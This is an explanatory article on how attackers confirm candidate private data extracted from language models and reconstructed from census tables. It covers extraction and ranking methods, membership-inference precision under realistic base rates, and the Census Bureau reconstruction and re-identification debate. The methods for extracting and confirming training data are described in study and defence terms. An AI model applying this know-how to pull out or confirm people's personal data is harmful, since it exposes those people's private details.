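# How attackers confirm private data extracted from generative models

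## What an attacker has to confirm, and why it is hard

A generative model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text, images or other data and produces material of the same kind. Most of that material is new, but some passages are memorized, meaning the model reproduces them because they were in its training data, not because they were easy to guess. Getting a model to output memorized passages is called extraction. It becomes a privacy problem when the training data contains people's names, phone numbers, passwords or medical records.

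Suppose a chatbot drafting a business email signs it "Ruth Calloway, 555-0142". The signature could come from a real email in the training data, or the model could have combined a plausible name with seven digits because digits tend to follow names at the bottom of emails. The reader does not have the training data and cannot tell which from the text alone. An output that may be real private data but that nobody has checked is a candidate. Confirmation, or verification, is any step that raises the attacker's justified confidence that a candidate is real.

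Published statistics raise the same difficulty. A census table gives counts of people by place and characteristic, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 in a district. It names nobody, but the confidential answers must match every count, so with enough tables an attacker can search for individual records that fit all the counts at once. This search is called reconstruction. The records it produces are also candidates, because a record can fit the tables without describing a real person.

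### Three questions about one phone number

Asking whether Ruth Calloway's number is real could mean three things: whether the string was in the training data, whether a Ruth Calloway exists and this is her number, and whether it still works. A phone number still works if the phone rings today, and an access key still works if it opens something. People tend to treat these as one question, but in real cases the answers can differ.

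A chatbot can give out a working phone number but attach it to the wrong person or business. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who got at least eight messages and calls meant for other people between August and October 2026. One came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy who wanted her money back, another from someone who wanted a used mountain bike, and another from a caller asking about an order of mangoes in Toledo. Where Fernando could find out how they had got his number, the source was mostly Google's Gemini Flash model, and in one case ChatGPT, which had given it to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work. Fernando came to doubt that hallucination alone could explain the repeated calls. His doubt is reasonable, but the calls alone do not show whether the number came from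 training data or from a web page that the chatbot had looked up.

The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that Meta's assistant gave a private person's number to a UK user who had asked how to reach a train company. Gizmodo (2026) retells a case from MIT Technology Review in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

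A string can also be true and in the training data but useless to an attacker. Much of the research on leaked contact details relies on the Enron emails, about half a million messages from the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They are part of The Pile, a public text collection that the developers of several open models used for training. When one of those models prints an Enron employee's old work address, the address did belong to that person, but few if any of the mailboxes can still be open. An access key that its owner has revoked is useless in the same way. Carriers reassign phone numbers, so a number that once reached an Enron trader may now belong to a stranger.

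A string can also be true without being memorized. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, point out that a model may produce a genuine Enron address by following the pattern first.last@enron.com, without copying it. They still count the address as leaked, since it exposes a real person's contact detail. If the model applies the same pattern to a company whose emails it never saw, it can produce a real, working address that was never in the training data.

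Memorized text can also be false or fictional. Large text collections contain novels, sample forms, typing errors and jokes, and a model can memorize a fictional character's phone number digit for digit. An attacker who proved that the number was in the training data would still have learned nothing about a real person.

The check an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants. A membership inference test estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. That may be enough for a litigant who wants to show that a company trained a model on hospital records. A fraudster with an extracted phone number needs to know whether it is correct and still works, which the test doesn't directly establish, and may not care how the model got it.

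### Generating candidates and sorting them

In an extraction attack, the attacker usually has the model generate many candidates and then ranks them by how likely each one is to be real.

Both stages lean on the way a language model handles text. The model works one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

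p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the full number has a probability of about 0.35. A random guess would be right one time in ten billion.

The attacker first samples many candidate texts from the model's probabilities, then scores each one. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) treats a targeted version as standard, in which the attacker already has the opening of a document and ranks the model's proposed continuations to find the true one.

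Some services return outputs without probabilities, so the attacker has to sort the outputs some other way. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, worked under that restriction with Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. They reasoned that the model should produce a memorized sequence repeatedly. For each short opening, they requested up to 30 continuations of 5,000 DNA letters, compared all the continuations with one another, and kept a group only if it had at least eight members and every pair was nearly identical. They aimed for about 2.7 million continuations over 304 runs, and this rule reduced them to 888 groups.

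Sorting candidates by score only ranks them, however good the score is. The attacker still has to pick a cut-off, accept the candidates above it and discard the rest, and may accept a false candidate or discard a genuine one.

### What the researcher can check and the attacker cannot

Published extraction studies can report how many candidates were real because the researchers can check each one against the training data or another confidential record. An attacker usually has no such record.

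Makhlouf and colleagues compiled a list of every email address and phone number that appears in both the original Enron emails and The Pile's version of them, 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in all. They then ran seven open models trained on The Pile, with 5,000 prompts per run. In one setting, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings per run that had the form of an email address, and about 27 of them were on the list. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, about 15 were. The list let the researchers discard the other 98%. An attacker who ran the same prompts would have no such list to separate the 27 addresses from the rest.

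Even this ground truth is incomplete, because the researchers checked only for Enron values. A genuine address from another part of The Pile counted as invented, so the 27 is a lower bound.

In the DNA study, Mao and colleagues also kept the attacker's part separate from the evaluator's. The attacker's procedure ended with the 888 groups. An evaluator then compared them with a portion of the training data that the procedure had never used, and found that 85 groups (9.6%) matched a training sequence over at least 500 letters. Such a match is weak evidence of memorization, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA. When the evaluator required a sequence to match a single training record and filtered out repetitive material, 22 groups remained.

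Access to the training data also lets researchers see when their method of ranking outputs is misleading. Perplexity, a standard score in this field, is low when the model assigned a text high probability, and in ordinary language a low value is a common hint of memorization. Mao and colleagues tested it on DNA by taking the output with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs. None of the 27 matched the training data, and 26 failed at least one of the study's checks for repetitive or overly simple sequence. The genuine matches had higher perplexity than the other outputs. An attacker who applied the rule from ordinary language, without the training data to check against, would have chosen 27 worthless sequences and had no sign of the mistake.

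### How often an accepted candidate is real

A test's true positive rate is the share of real candidates it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of false candidates it accepts. An attacker would most like to know the test's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are real, because it measures how far to trust an acceptance. The base rate is the share of all candidates, before testing, that are real.

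Recall is the share of all real items that the attacker finds. It can be far lower than the true positive rate because items the model never printed count as misses in recall. Across all 63 runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 of the 86,689 Enron addresses, about 2%. Even a perfect test on that output would accept all 1,843 and leave recall at about 2%.

Precision follows from the other rates by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Write π for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Pick a candidate at random. The chance that it is real and the test accepts it is π × t. The chance that it is false and the test accepts it anyway is (1 − π) × f. Precision is the first of these as a share of the two together:

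precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

One of the better tests in the study by Al Sahili and colleagues accepted 40.9% of real candidates and 5% of false ones, on a benchmark where about half the candidates were real. At those rates, if 5,000 of 10,000 candidates were real, the test would accept 2,045 real ones and 250 false ones. About 89% of its acceptances would be correct, a precision high enough to be quite useful to an attacker.

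If only 100 of the 10,000 candidates are real (an illustrative 1%), the same test accepts about 41 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 9,900 false candidates, which is 495. Precision is then 41 out of 536, or about 8%. The test's error rates are the same as before, but there are now so many more false candidates that the 5% it accepts far outnumber the real ones it accepts.

Working in odds makes the arithmetic easier to carry around. The odds that an accepted candidate is real equal the odds beforehand multiplied by t/f, and here t/f is 40.9/5, or about 8.2. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by about eight, whatever they were. Starting from even odds that is plenty. Starting from 1 to 99 it yields roughly 1 to 12. To reach 90% precision from there the attacker would need a ratio of 891, which means a test that still accepts 40.9% of the real candidates but lets through only one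 false candidate in about 2,200, where this one lets through one in 20. (Differential privacy, the addition of calibrated noise so that one person's data can change any result's probability only by a bounded factor, puts a ceiling on this same ratio for any test of membership.)

The DNA study measured a case worse than the 1% example above. Mao and colleagues scored 11,100 generation attempts by perplexity, of which 39 had produced a genuine extraction, a base rate of 0.35%. Their best cut-off accepted 841 attempts, including 16 of the 39, which gave a true positive rate of 41%, almost the same as in the example, and a precision of 1.9%. They used the labels to choose the cut-off, so an attacker without labels should expect to do worse.

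For years most research on membership inference did not run into this problem, because researchers typically tested equal numbers of members (records from the training data) and non-members, which fixes the base rate at 50%. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, objected that members may be only a small fraction of the records an attacker considers. They proposed judging tests by precision in that setting, where earlier attacks failed but one they built themselves could still reach high precision. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) goes further, arguing that nearly the whole literature makes a base-rate error. It adds that the error is easy to fix, since anyone can convert published true and false positive rates into precision for whatever mix of members and non-members seems realistic.

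The conversion depends on an accurate false positive rate, f, which is hard to estimate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines one of the strongest membership tests, which compares the target model's behaviour on a record with that of models trained with and without it. When the researchers tuned the cut-off on the target model itself, the false positive rate was zero, for which the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. When they set the cut-off using shadow models, stand-ins that an attacker can train, and assumed that 10% or fewer of the records were members, precision was often far too low to support a confident claim about a particular person. They do not conclude that the risk is gone, because an attacker can still use a list of moderately likely members to decide where to look next.

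An attacker also has to know the base rate, which depends on the model and the prompts, and there is no obvious place to look it up. Using a single style of prompt, Makhlouf and colleagues found that the share of printed email addresses that were real rose from 0.3% to 7.5% across their models. The last column below shows how the test from the worked example would perform at those base rates, generously assuming that it works as well on email addresses as on its own benchmark. The number in each model's name is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training (M for million, B for billion).

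| Model | Real addresses among those printed, per run | Base rate | Precision after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 of 379 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 263 of 6,382 | 4.1% | 26% |
| GPT-J-6B | 374 of 4,963 | 7.5% | 40% |

With the same test and the same prompts, one in 50 accepted addresses is real for the smallest model and two in five for the largest. An attacker with no ground truth cannot tell from the list of accepted addresses alone which rate applies.

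## Three views of how far an attacker's uncertainty protects people

An attacker with a list of accepted email addresses is in a weak position if they cannot tell whether one in 50 or two in five are real. Researchers disagree about how much that uncertainty protects the people on the list, and they have debated this most fully for the US census.

The Census Bureau attacked its own published tables from 2010 by reconstructing individual records from them and linking many of those records to names. It concluded that its old protections had failed, and for the 2020 census it added random noise to its counts, following differential privacy. Demographers and statisticians objected that the noise damaged the tables and that the attack had proved little, because an outsider could not have known which of its results were right.

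The dispute still affects policy. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports a June 2026 order that bars the Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. That leaves it with rounding, grouping and withholding figures. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (APDU, 2026), even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the ban.

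This argument has produced three positions, all of which also apply to text extracted from language models. Their supporters overlap. For example, Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, has co-written papers that support two of them.

### Without confirmation, a guess discloses nothing

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticize the Bureau for counting its matches without comparing them with a null model, in this case random guessing. A census block is the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes counts. On a block with a few hundred residents, most combinations of age and sex belong to somebody, so an invented 34-year-old woman will usually match a real one. Their simulated guesses matched nearly as often as the Bureau's records did, and they concluded that the reconstruction "performs little better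 than a roll of the dice".

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), the computer scientist Paul Francis imagines a table with thousands of rows and a single column for sex. Anyone who knows roughly how many men and women it contains can rebuild it almost perfectly without harming anyone's privacy. He also shows that an attacker who knows only people's addresses and assumes that everyone belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block does better than the Census Bureau's attack did.

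Other critics focus on what the attacker can do with a candidate record. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a vast number of different record sets fit the same tables, and that each one attaches different names to the records. He describes a contest in which the attacker claims that a record belongs to a certain man, and the agency responds with another set of records, equally consistent with the tables, in which the record belongs to the man's neighbour. The agency "never actually confirms or denies the adversary's claim", and the attacker has no way to prove it.

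An attacker could ask people directly. Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, grants that a private investigator might check the records in the field, but expects that after finding most of them wrong, "they would give up the pointless exercise".

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Most candidates are false, and an attacker could have produced many of the true ones by guessing.
2. A guess discloses something about a person only if the attacker has better grounds for believing it than chance provides.
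3. The true candidates look like the false ones, and an outsider has "no means of determining if any particular inference was true".
4. Checking candidates one by one costs effort, and an attacker who keeps finding errors will stop.

Therefore the candidates pose no realistic threat, and the data holder has no reason to distort what it publishes in order to prevent them.

The argument depends on premise 3. When Ruggles wrote, he could quote the Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, who had said that an outside attacker "has no means of confirming" the matches. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, disagreed, for reasons given below. Dwork objects that premise 3 may hold today but fail later.

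Holders of this view also point to the historical record. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. In reply, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) ask in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* "what is the incentive for an attacker to reveal a breach". They add that the Bureau's policy is generally not to confirm suspected breaches publicly. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence for either side, because the record would be the same whether nobody had succeeded or those who succeeded had kept quiet.

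Premise 3 seems plausible at first for language models, because an invented email address has the same form as a real one.

### An attacker can keep the sure cases and drop the rest

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidates, of which 5,000 are real. An attacker who acts on all of them would fail 19 times in 20. Suppose also that 2,000 candidates carry a visible mark of reliability, and that 1,800 of these are real. An attacker who acts only on the marked candidates would fail one time in ten. The other 3,200 real candidates are among the 98,000 that the attacker ignores, and 95% of the full list is still false.

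This is a selective attack, in which the attacker answers only when confident and abstains on everything else. A short inequality shows why average error rates give so little reassurance against it. Let a be the share of all candidates that are real, c the share on which the attacker acts, and p the precision among those. The real candidates that the attacker acts on cannot outnumber all the real candidates, so

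c × p ≤ a

When a is 5%, p can reach 100% as long as the attacker acts on no more than 5% of the list. A high overall error rate therefore limits how many people the attacker can expose, but not how sure the attacker can be about those few.

The attacker still needs a mark of reliability, and the strongest kind is proof. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, looked for it in the tables. They had a solver work out how much two sets of records could differ while both fitted every table. Where the answer was zero, only one set of records was possible, and an attacker could establish this without seeing any confidential data. Such an attacker, they write, might simply settle for the 97 million people in those blocks. (The certainty is about the Bureau's internal file, in which it had swapped some households between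 areas to protect them, so a certain record may still describe the wrong household.)

A small example shows how totals can confirm themselves. It comes from Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a guest post that many of her colleagues co-signed. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency may not reveal any single firm's headcount, so it publishes only totals that cover two firms. With invented figures, these might be:

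| Firms in the total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 20 |
| Both bottling companies | 25 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler) | 32 |

The four firms together employ 17 + 28 = 45 people. The two publicly owned firms employ 32 of them, which leaves 13 at the North Bend bottler and the South Bend brewery. The North Bend total and the brewery total add up to 37, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and those 13 people once. Subtracting the 13 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. No other number fits the totals, so nobody needs to call the brewery to check.

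Repetition is weaker evidence that a record is real. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized reconstruction many times and ranked each record by how often it appeared. An attacker could use this ranking to "prioritize subsequent exploitation of private data", for instance by starting identity theft with the top-ranked records.

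Dick and colleagues' reason for trusting the ranking also explains how an attacker without the confidential data might measure the accuracy of a reconstruction. They assume that each run draws at random from all the datasets that could have produced the published figures, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. The true dataset is then one more draw of the same kind, so two runs should agree with each other, on average, as often as one run agrees with the truth. The attacker can measure the agreement between runs without seeing the confidential data. Dick and colleagues concede that the assumption is generally unrealistic and that they "have no formal evidence to support it". They rely on experiments, in which the top-ranked records were mostly real.

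Repetition does not always work so well, and most of the repeated sequences in the DNA study failed to match the training data.

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues apply the same standard to membership tests on machine-learning models. They measure how many members a test finds while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member, since a test can be dangerous to a few people even if it does no better than chance on everyone else.

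The selective argument, then, is:

1. An attacker gains from the candidates they get right and loses little by ignoring the others.
2. A high average error rate is compatible with near-certainty about a chosen few.
3. Something the attacker already holds, such as the published tables or a model's own scores, marks out a group of candidates that are mostly real.

Therefore a release can expose many people even when most of the candidates drawn from it are false.

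Ruggles, Muralidhar and Francis all reject premise 3. Francis writes that "the attacker does not know whether a reconstructed record is correct or not", so the attacker has no basis for answering on some records and abstaining on others. Dwork accepts the premise for exact census tables, but she would not call a release safe just because nobody had yet found such a group in it.

Premise 3 also reduces how much checking an attacker needs to do. Jessica Hullman's *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* quotes a court declaration in which Abowd says that an attacker could contact a sample of the people they had linked to records to estimate how many links were correct. In the example above, an attacker who called 100 of the 2,000 marked people and found 90 correct could estimate that roughly 84% to 96% of all 2,000 were correct, without calling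 the other 1,900. Ruggles's investigator gives up because the leads come from the whole unsorted set. If the leads were sorted first, most of the early calls would succeed.

The critics' best objection is that the sorting picks out the wrong people. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), including Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, reran the experiments of Dick and colleagues in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*. The records that came back most often were ones that many residents shared. If ten people have the same record, an attacker can be sure that it is real and still have at most a one in ten chance of tying it to the right person. People with rare records, whom a correct reconstruction would endanger most, did not appear near the top of the ranking.

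Dick and colleagues replied that sharing public traits with other people does not protect someone if they all have the same private traits too. If two married men of 46 have the same race and education, and also the same income and citizenship, an attacker who recovers their common record learns both men's incomes without having to decide which row belongs to whom. Sánchez and colleagues accept this only if everyone with the same public traits has the same income, the data cover the whole population, and the reconstruction does not also produce false versions of the record. They judge that the last condition fails because the method generated at least four times as many distinct false records as there were distinct real ones. That count seems to include records that appeared only rarely, though, and a selective attacker would have discarded those.

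The crowd matters less for text from a language model, where a leaked email signature usually comes with the name attached.

### Protection should not rest on the attacker's doubt

Dwork and others who work on differential privacy instead start by asking what counts as a disclosure. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The studies did not violate his privacy, since scientists had established the link before he was born. Bun and colleagues write that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

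The leave-one-out test compares what an attacker could infer about Mr S from the published statistics with what the attacker could infer if the statistics were computed without Mr S's record. Anything the attacker can infer only when the record is included was disclosed by including it. If the attacker can infer the same things either way, the record disclosed nothing, however much the attacker knows about Mr S.

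Ruggles and Francis agree with the test on one important point, that a good guess from general facts is not a breach. Francis found that guessing each block's majority group works just as well on the noisy tables, and took this as a sign that the Bureau had measured the wrong thing. Bun and colleagues saw a similar finding by other researchers as a sign that the noise was working as intended, because it hid individuals and left the general pattern visible.

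They disagree about which people to average over. Suppose a block has 100 residents, 99 of them White and one an Asian woman who is the only woman there in her early seventies. Guessing that everyone is White is right for 99 people and an exact reconstruction is right for all 100, so the attack is only one percentage point more accurate on average. But for the woman, the attacker goes from certainly wrong to certainly right, and the tables could not have revealed her race if she had left the form blank. Abowd and colleagues focus on people like her and use the leave-one-out test to explain why the others matter less.

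The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a simpler requirement in 1977, roughly that a release should teach nobody anything new about anyone. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can achieve a natural version of this, because the attacker may hold side information. For example, someone who knows that a colleague earns twice the local average learns the colleague's salary when the average is published, whether or not the colleague answered the survey.

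Side information also explains why these researchers put so little weight on an attacker's current uncertainty. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues discuss an attacker who has recovered a sensitive fact about a person with certain attributes but does not yet know who that person is. They call the attacker's ignorance "scant comfort", as the attacker may find out later. Some attackers will act without confirming a match, and Abowd and colleagues remark that an attacker "may not care about the quality" of the matches. Strangers called Fernando, the Spanish engineer, about mangoes although none of them had confirmed anything.

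Set out in steps:

1. A data holder cannot know what information and tools attackers will have in future, and cannot take back what it has published.
2. Doubt that shields a person today may therefore disappear, and some attackers will act on doubtful candidates anyway.
3. No useful release can prevent all new inferences about a person, but it can limit the inferences that depend on that person's own record.
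4. A measure of disclosure should count those inferences and no others.

Therefore the right test of a release is how much it would change if one person's record were missing, and whether an attacker can confirm a candidate does not affect the result.

The critics reject premise 4. *It's None of Their Damn Business* describes the older standard, under which the Bureau tried to ensure that nobody could work out which person had given a particular answer. By that standard, a record that no outsider can link to a name is safe, even if it exists only because one person filled in a form. Abowd and colleagues accept the leave-one-out test, but they measure how badly a release fails it by counting how many of the attacker's inferences about vulnerable people are correct. Their argument therefore gives confirmation a role that Dwork's does not.

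The test can miss a disclosure about a whole group. Jarmin and colleagues, who favour it over the alternatives, describe a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer, and they call that a breach of confidentiality for all ten. But if any one man's record is removed, the data still show that nine out of nine have cancer, so the test, applied to one man at a time, would register almost nothing. Jarmin and colleagues concede that no measure of disclosure risk meets all of their requirements. The test has the same problem with the guessable Enron addresses, since leaving out one employee's mail would not stop a spammer from getting her address.

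### The questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what people are owed, and no experiment will settle that. The rest comes down to five questions:

1. Does published material confirm itself? Abowd and colleagues found that the tables often leave only one possible set of records, while Muralidhar found a practically infinite number. Part of the difference is that the first result gives ages in ranges and the second tries to recover exact ages.
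2. Do a language model's scores confirm its output? A model has no tables that its text must fit, so an attacker would have to rely on signs such as high probability or repetition.
3. Can an attacker trust those scores without the training data to compare them with?
4. What do outside checks cost? Ruggles has a private investigator in mind, whose time is expensive. Language models that can search for people may do some of the same work far more cheaply.
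5. Does an attacker need certainty at all? A burglar choosing one house might want it. Someone sending a million fraudulent messages can afford to be wrong about most of them.

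## Can reconstructed census records be confirmed from published tables?

In 2010, one census block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. The Census Bureau published a table of sex by age for that block, with a 1 in the cell for the resident's sex and age band and zeros in the others. The tables of race and of Hispanic ethnicity also had a single 1 each, so anyone could read the resident's sex, age band, race and ethnicity from the published tables. Abowd and colleagues use this block to show that a table of counts can contain the same information as a person's record.

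The 2010 census tables are a good test of whether published tables can confirm the records reconstructed from them. Outsiders have all the tables they need to reconstruct records, and Abowd and colleagues could also compare their reconstruction with the answers people gave.

### Working back from counts to people

In a block with more residents, nobody can read the records straight off the tables, because the counts may combine in many ways. Abowd and colleagues treated the problem as a set of equations. They listed every kind of person the tables distinguish, by sex, 38 age bands and 126 combinations of race and ethnicity, which makes 9,576 kinds. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each kind, and every published count is the sum of some of them:

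A × x = c

Here x is the list of unknown numbers, c is the list of published counts, and A marks which kinds of people each count includes.

A block has fewer published counts than unknowns, so algebra alone would usually allow infinitely many solutions. But the unknowns are numbers of people, so they must be whole and can't be negative, and most of the counts for a small block are zero. If a block has no Asian women, the number of Asian women at each age must also be zero.

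Researchers gave a solver 34 sets of tables, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts (a tract is a group of neighbouring blocks with a few thousand residents in all). It returned one record for each of the 308.7 million people in the census. Two of the tables give the exact number of men and of women in every age band, so an attacker can copy sex and age band without error. Each person's race, ethnicity and exact age within the band remain uncertain.

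### Testing whether only one answer fits

Solution variability is the measure behind the earlier finding that the tables often allow only one set of records, and an outsider can compute it from the tables alone. The solver compares the set it has found with the most different set that also fits. For a block with N residents,

solution variability = 100 × D / 2N

where D is the largest difference the solver can find, added up over all kinds of people. Changing one record takes a person out of one kind and puts a person into another, which adds 2 to D, so the formula divides by 2N. A result of 10 means that at most a tenth of the records could be different. A result of zero means that only one set of records fits, and it must then be the set from which the Bureau made the tables.

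An invented census block has four residents, a woman and a man aged 30 to 34 and a woman and a man aged 70 to 74. Three are White and one is Asian, and the attacker wants to know which one is Asian.

| Tables the attacker has | Sets of records that fit | Solution variability |
|---|---|---|
| Sex by age; race | 4 | 50% |
| The same, plus race by sex | 2 | 50% |
| The same, plus sex by age for each race | 1 | 0% |

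With only a total for each race, the Asian resident could be any of the four. If the solver's first answer makes the younger woman Asian, it can find another in which the younger man is Asian, and the two answers differ on two of the four records. A table of race by sex rules out the men, but the Asian resident could still be either woman. A table of sex by age for each race shows which one she is.

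Abowd and colleagues ran the test on all 6.2 million inhabited blocks. They report zero variability for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, or nearly a third of the population. Their breakdown by block size adds up to slightly less, 69.4% of blocks and 88.6 million people. The difference seems to come from larger blocks where the variability was just above zero. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could differ from the Bureau's file on one or more of the characteristics, with age counted in bands.

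The 20.1% is a cautious upper bound. The solver found that about 10% of the records in one set could change. Two other sets could each differ from that set by this much, but in different records, so the researchers doubled the figure. They also loosened the constraints from the tract tables to make the national computation manageable, which can only increase the number of record sets that fit.

An attacker could narrow the answers further by using more tables. An earlier run with 32 sets of tables gave a single answer for 65% of blocks and 82.9 million people, and adding two tables on race extended this to another 14.3 million people. The final run used only 18 of the 177 tables the Bureau had published for blocks. The researchers released their code, so outsiders can repeat this part of the work for any place.

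### The objection that many answers fit

Muralidhar's objection, that a vast number of record sets fit the same tables, is correct if the records have to include exact ages. Suppose ten residents each belong to a different combination of sex and five-year age band. If nothing else in the tables narrows their ages, each resident could be any of five ages, so the ages alone allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sets of records. But if the tables fix the race and ethnicity in each band, every resident's race and ethnicity, which this attacker wanted to learn, are the same in all 9.8 million sets.

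Most of the mismatched records in the national reconstruction had the right age band but the wrong exact age. When Abowd and colleagues required exact ages, 48.5% of their records matched the Census Bureau's file. When they required only the right age band, 95.2% matched.

Muralidhar's imagined contest also turns out differently in a block with only one answer. If nobody else there shares the man's sex and age band, the agency cannot produce a set of records that gives his record to a neighbour. It can only change his exact age by a year or two. It cannot change the age of residents aged 21 or younger, because the tables list each year of age up to 21 separately. Commercial databases often lack information about children, so an attacker may learn more from census tables about children than about anyone else.

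The objection still partly holds in the other 30% of blocks, where more than 200 million people live, but the reconstruction was usually correct in those blocks too. In blocks of 100 to 249 residents, only 11.4% of people lived where just one set of records fits the tables, yet 94.0% of the reconstructed records matched the Bureau's file. An attacker who has only the tables cannot tell which 6% are wrong, although the solver gives the maximum number of errors possible.

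### What a unique answer matches

If only one set of records fits the published tables, it must match the Bureau's swapped file, but it may differ from the answers people gave. The Bureau had exchanged the locations of some pairs of households in neighbouring areas that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. It was more likely to swap households in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique on the block.

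Researchers with access to both files can count how often a record in the swapped file matches a resident's own answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

| Residents in the block | People in blocks of this size | Share living where only one answer fits | Records in the swapped file that agree with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 million | 99.3% | 74.0% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 million | 71.6% | 94.1% |
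| 50–99 | 69.1 million | 31.1% | 96.5% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 million | 11.4% | 98.0% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 million | 2.7% | 98.7% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 million | 0.7% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 million | 1.2% | 99.3% |

In the smallest blocks, an attacker can be certain about the file behind the tables and still be wrong about the people. Nearly everyone in these blocks lives in one where only one set of records fits the published tables, but about one record in four describes none of the block's real residents. The Yankton record, for example, may belong to someone who lived alone a few miles away.

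The larger exposure is in blocks of 10 to 49 people. More than half of the people in blocks of this size, about 48 million, live where only one set of records fits the published tables. After swapping, about 94% of the records in those blocks still matched what residents had reported. An attacker could not have measured that rate from the tables, but one who knew that the Bureau had swapped only a small share of households could have concluded that most of the records were right.

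### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker would need a separate list with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker uses each address to find the census block, looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and assigns that record's race and ethnicity to the named person. Abowd and colleagues call this candidate match a putative re-identification.

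They then looked each person up in the confidential census answers. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity all matched, and they reported precision as the share of putative re-identifications that were confirmed. An outside attacker could check a small sample at best.

They tried the attack with two lists. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial companies around 2010. Only 37.1% of its usable records matched the census on person, block, sex and age band. The other list represented an attacker with much better information. It took people's identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself and left out race and ethnicity.

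Ruggles and Van Riper asked for the attack to be compared with guessing, and Francis found that guessing the most common race and ethnicity on a block worked better than the attack. Abowd and colleagues then tested that method, along with four other ways of assigning race and ethnicity.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Precision with commercial list | Precision with high-quality list |
|---|---|---|
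| People's own census answers | 49.4% | 86.1% |
| The Bureau's swapped file | 48.5% | 85.3% |
| The reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| The block's commonest race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| A random draw in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% |

With the commercial list, guessing did better than the reconstruction. With the high-quality list, the reconstruction was ahead by 1.3 percentage points, or about 3.4 million people out of 267.8 million. Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing looks comparable at the national level, but they fault Ruggles and Van Riper for letting one real person count as the match for many guesses. If a block has one 34-year-old woman and a guesser invents five, that method counts five matches instead of one. The guesses in the table above follow the stricter rule, and the national result still favours the critics.

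Guessing the most common race does well partly because the attack has to choose between records that match a person equally well. Suppose ten people on a block share a sex and an age band, and nine are White and one is Asian. Even an attacker with ten correct records doesn't know which belongs to whom. Assigning the records at random gets the race right for 8.2 people on average, while guessing White for everyone gets nine right.

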